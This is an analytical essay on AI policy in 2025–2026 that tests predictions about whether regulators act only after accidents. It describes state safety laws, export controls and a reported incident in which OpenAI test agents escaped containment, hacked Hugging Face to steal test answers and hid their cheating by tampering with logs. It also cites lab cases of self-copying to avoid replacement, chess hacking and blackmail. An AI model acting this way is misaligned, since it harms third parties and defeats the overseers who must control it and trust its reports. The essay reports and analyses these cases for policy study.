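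The drug law of 1962 fits well with the idea that blame is important. The account of nuclear power is weaker, because orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. One reader, replying to the essay, imagines a nuclear explosion that some experts attribute to an AI system and others to human hackers, terrorists or an accident. By the time the evidence points to AI, the explosion is no longer news. If people can't agree on the cause, there is no clear target for the kind of blame that moved senators in 1962.

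Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise against waiting for an accident. They call the response to laboratory warnings a "collective shrug", although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already listed loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

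Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an accident with a weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue for a smarter model that would be harder to trick. They think a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. The attacks of 11 September 2001 helped American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. This view is close to the second prediction, and the Iraq example shows that a plan can be ready without being suited to the problem. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the further concern that people may no longer recognise a warning, because the quality of public information has declined.

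David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, rejects the comparison with ordinary industries. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in those industries because their own lives were not clearly at stake. He expects them to treat AI like a possible war once they understand that a single incident could kill everyone, including them. He thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison than reactors or drugs, because governments grasped their destructive power before anyone had detonated one. He adds that public concern was growing fast in 2026, partly because of less harmful events such as that year's Hugging Face incident.

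Krueger has found a real difference between AI and the historical cases, in which members of Congress did not have to believe that a technology could cause human extinction. But his argument depends on politicians believing this about AI, and laboratory studies graded "weakly plausible" may not persuade them. His example of the atomic bomb also shows that leaders can take a danger seriously without limiting it, since several governments responded to the possibility of a bomb by trying to build one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe how great powers seriously discussed international control of dangerous nuclear work after the war. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, apparently because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

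If Krueger is right, the first prediction should fail because governments will adopt binding limits before any serious accident. If they adopt none even after their leaders say publicly that AI could kill everyone, that will be strong evidence against his theory.

Every accident in the nuclear and drug histories left regulators, companies and legislatures able to respond. But Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would already have lost by the time a hostile superintelligence existed, so nobody could learn from its first serious attack. No history of regulation could include an accident that left nobody able to respond, so these recoveries are not evidence that recovery is always possible. The last three predictions can therefore apply only to accidents that leave a working government.

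The 698 incidents found on X show that today's systems fail in small ways, but they don't show that a much more capable system would have small failures before a large one. Small failures are useful only if somebody collects them and passes on the lessons. The operators at Three Mile Island were never told the lesson of Davis-Besse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to look for AI incidents on social media, and they write that nobody monitors such incidents across all AI models.

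## How well do the predictions fit AI policy in 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By then three American states had enacted safety laws for advanced AI models, and the federal government had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. These earlier measures show how far governments will go without a serious accident. The response to the break-in is evidence about the other predictions, but lawmakers have had less than five months to act.

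### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

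None of this sets a safety standard that a model has to meet. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before passing SB 53, legislators weakened it by dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

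Misalignment research was one of several reasons for SB 53. The committee's analysis cited laboratory experiments in which a model copied its code onto the computer meant for its replacement, and models hacked their opponent when they were losing at chess. It also cited an early version of Anthropic's blackmail test. The committee also acknowledged that the evidence was limited and that experts disagreed about the risk. These experiments were a small part of a discussion that also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and propaganda. The law, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks but does not name any experiment.

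New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). The bill's supporters mostly cited misuse. The New York State Senate's press release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited surveillance and fraud that relied on American models, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

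Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of California's law. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

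The lost ban is the most direct evidence on the first prediction, because both houses had passed a binding limit without waiting for an accident. But its loss may have more to do with lobbying than with the research. Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, complained that technology and venture capital firms had tried to write their own safety laws. However good the evidence is, such firms have more reason to fight a limit on releases than a duty to publish.

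Illinois went slightly further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan makes its models safe. Daniel Didech, the sponsor in the Illinois House, said the harms were already real. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Didech cited a mass shooting he said was inspired by AI, an attack on a water utility, and Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. His examples mainly concerned what people might do with AI, rather than misalignment.

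The break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain the Illinois law. The legislature passed the law on 29 May 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The break-in began three days later and became public on 16 July. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

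### When deception counts as an incident

Under SB 53, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception counts as a critical safety incident only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer would therefore not have to report a result like Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

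The exemption is sensible, since a company that had to report every successful test might run fewer of them. But the July break-in is hard to classify because it happened during a test and had real effects outside it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and according to later Senate testimony, the agents also tried to hide their cheating. Lawyers could argue either that OpenAI had to report this to California or that the risk of catastrophe was too small to require a report. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

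The clause on deception is the only one that could plausibly apply, because the law's other kinds of critical safety incident all require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### Export controls in June

The federal government had opposed most AI regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic's presentation of Mythos alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that President Trump issued an executive order in early June inviting developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly did not authorise a licensing system.

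Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI said officials had also asked it to hold back the initial release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

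This was an enforceable limit on AI models, and no serious accident came before it. It does not refute the first prediction as worded, because officials were worried about what hackers could do with the models, not about misalignment. But it shows that a government can act on a demonstration. A hacking demonstration is also easier to check than most findings about misalignment, because a way around a safeguard either works or doesn't. The blackmail rate in Anthropic's study, by contrast, depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the scenario.

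### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

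Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Most of the attempts failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, but the agents gained administrative access to internal systems and reached some source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to this kind of test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software, and there were no reported injuries.

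Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented". The break-in was a small accident for Hugging Face, but the same agents might have attacked a hospital, so it was arguably also a near miss for everyone else. Kahn and Forlini write that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and ask whether the break-in was that event.

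### Poor security or misalignment?

Many security experts blame OpenAI more than its models. Recorded Future, a security company, argues that once OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards, it should have isolated them more strictly, monitored them more closely and used automatic shutdown. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, denies that the agent went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this view, the incident shows a problem with laboratory security and does little to confirm the research on misalignment.

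OpenAI's security clearly failed, but poor isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. This is even harder to explain as a security failure, because OpenAI wanted high scores but did not want its agents to deceive it about how they had earned them.

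Both diagnoses can be right, just as the accident at Three Mile Island required both a stuck valve and operators who cut back the pumps. But the two diagnoses lead to different rules. Engineers already know how to isolate a computer, so a regulator could write a standard for that fairly soon. Nobody has a comparably reliable method for making a model pursue only the goals its developer intends.

The incident closely resembles the chess experiment that California's analysis cited, in which losing models hacked their opponent. It has little in common with the blackmail study, where a model faced replacement and a conflict over its goals.

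### Many bills and no federal law

OpenAI responded first, promising a review with outside advisers and a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also said it had added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that the company had not already been doing this.

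On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The break-in that drew attention to the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

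The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other representatives introduced in September, addresses uncontrolled agents more directly. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding, monitoring and cutting off AI agents on an organisation's network. Those standards might help a future victim, but the bill would not directly require developers to contain the agents they are testing.

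On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their agents cause. Most of the other Republicans present worried about falling behind China, while Democrats pressed for mandatory safety standards, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before, technology executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce them in court.

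In a different breach, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" that the government was planning tighter rules. Earlier disclosure would have warned regulators weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

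| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published safety plans, incident reports | Law, in force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new office | Law, takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties, with annual audits | Law, takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing before release | Issued; no duty on companies to take part |
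| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Forced Anthropic to disable the models | Lifted after two weeks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal power to order a shutdown | Bill in a House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for controlling agents | Bill, introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of developers, with limits on state rules | Bill in the House, with changes proposed in November |
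| Hawley's liability proposal | Companies pay for damage by recklessly designed agents | Announced in September |
| White House commitments | Controls and audits by companies | Signed; not legally binding |
| Australian response to the Medicare breach | Tighter rules for AI | Planned |

### A researcher's warning

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Neither reported a new accident, but lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Democrats led the calls for new rules, and some Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz, who was already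 working on a bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune. OpenAI said the same week that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements.

This may not be a real counterexample to the idea that only accidents get attention, because the warning came less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and several similar incidents had come out by then. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies cited "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" together as reasons for binding standards. The incidents had probably made the warning easier to believe, and the warning gave politicians a person to respond to. Kefauver's staff had also needed such a person in 1962, when the facts about thalidomide were months old and they offered a reporter the story of Frances Kelsey.

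The attention did not produce a law. Senators were discussing a legal duty for developers to take reasonable steps against harm, and the government might also have been able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 11 September, the talks had run into disagreements over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). A few days later, members of both parties expected nothing to pass soon. Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

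### Verdicts on the four predictions

Warner made that remark eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so he evidently did not think the break-in had been such a moment. The break-in is therefore a weak test of the predictions about serious accidents. If it doesn't count as a serious accident, the period for judging those predictions has not begun.

The evidence supports the first prediction, that laboratory findings alone lead to disclosure duties but not binding limits. All three state laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases. But misalignment findings were never the only evidence behind these laws, so the support is weaker than it looks. The export controls also show that the prediction fails when extended from misalignment to dangerous abilities in general.

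It is too early to judge the second prediction, that rules adopted after an accident mostly reuse earlier drafts, because Congress has adopted no such rules. Several of the bills do have earlier origins, however. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June, which already included twice-yearly audits of leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Thune said in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act are very unlikely to have written it in two days, and SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024. If Congress passes any of these bills, the prediction will probably hold. Hawley's liability proposal, which he announced after the break-in, would be better evidence against it, although the idea of holding AI developers liable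 is older.

The third prediction, that the speed of regulation depends on existing powers or a pending bill, has partial support. In June the government acted within days, using export controls it already had. No agency had similarly clear authority over what OpenAI did inside its own laboratory. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, suggested using the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices, but that power is much weaker than the NRC's power to keep a reactor shut. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, so a court may act before Congress does.

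Congress has been slower than in 1962. Kennedy signed a law 87 days after the *Post* story about thalidomide, but by 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had not passed one. Several bills were waiting this time too. This delay does not contradict the prediction, which is only that a quick law requires a waiting bill. It is too early to tell whether Congress will pass a law within a year.

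The fourth prediction is that policymakers discount findings that are overconfident or come from an interested party until an accident fits them. It has done worst, and the evidence so far mostly contradicts it. Some officials did discount such findings. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to win favourable regulation. But California's committee cited Anthropic's own blackmail test although no such accident had happened, New York's sponsors cited OpenAI's tests, and Didech cited Mythos. The federal government's attitude also changed after the demonstration of Mythos in April, three months before the break-in.

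The prediction of suspicion may have failed because it was based on WASH-1400, a study that found reactor accident risks to be low, whereas these AI companies were reporting dangers in their own products. The prediction might still hold when a company claims that its models are safe.
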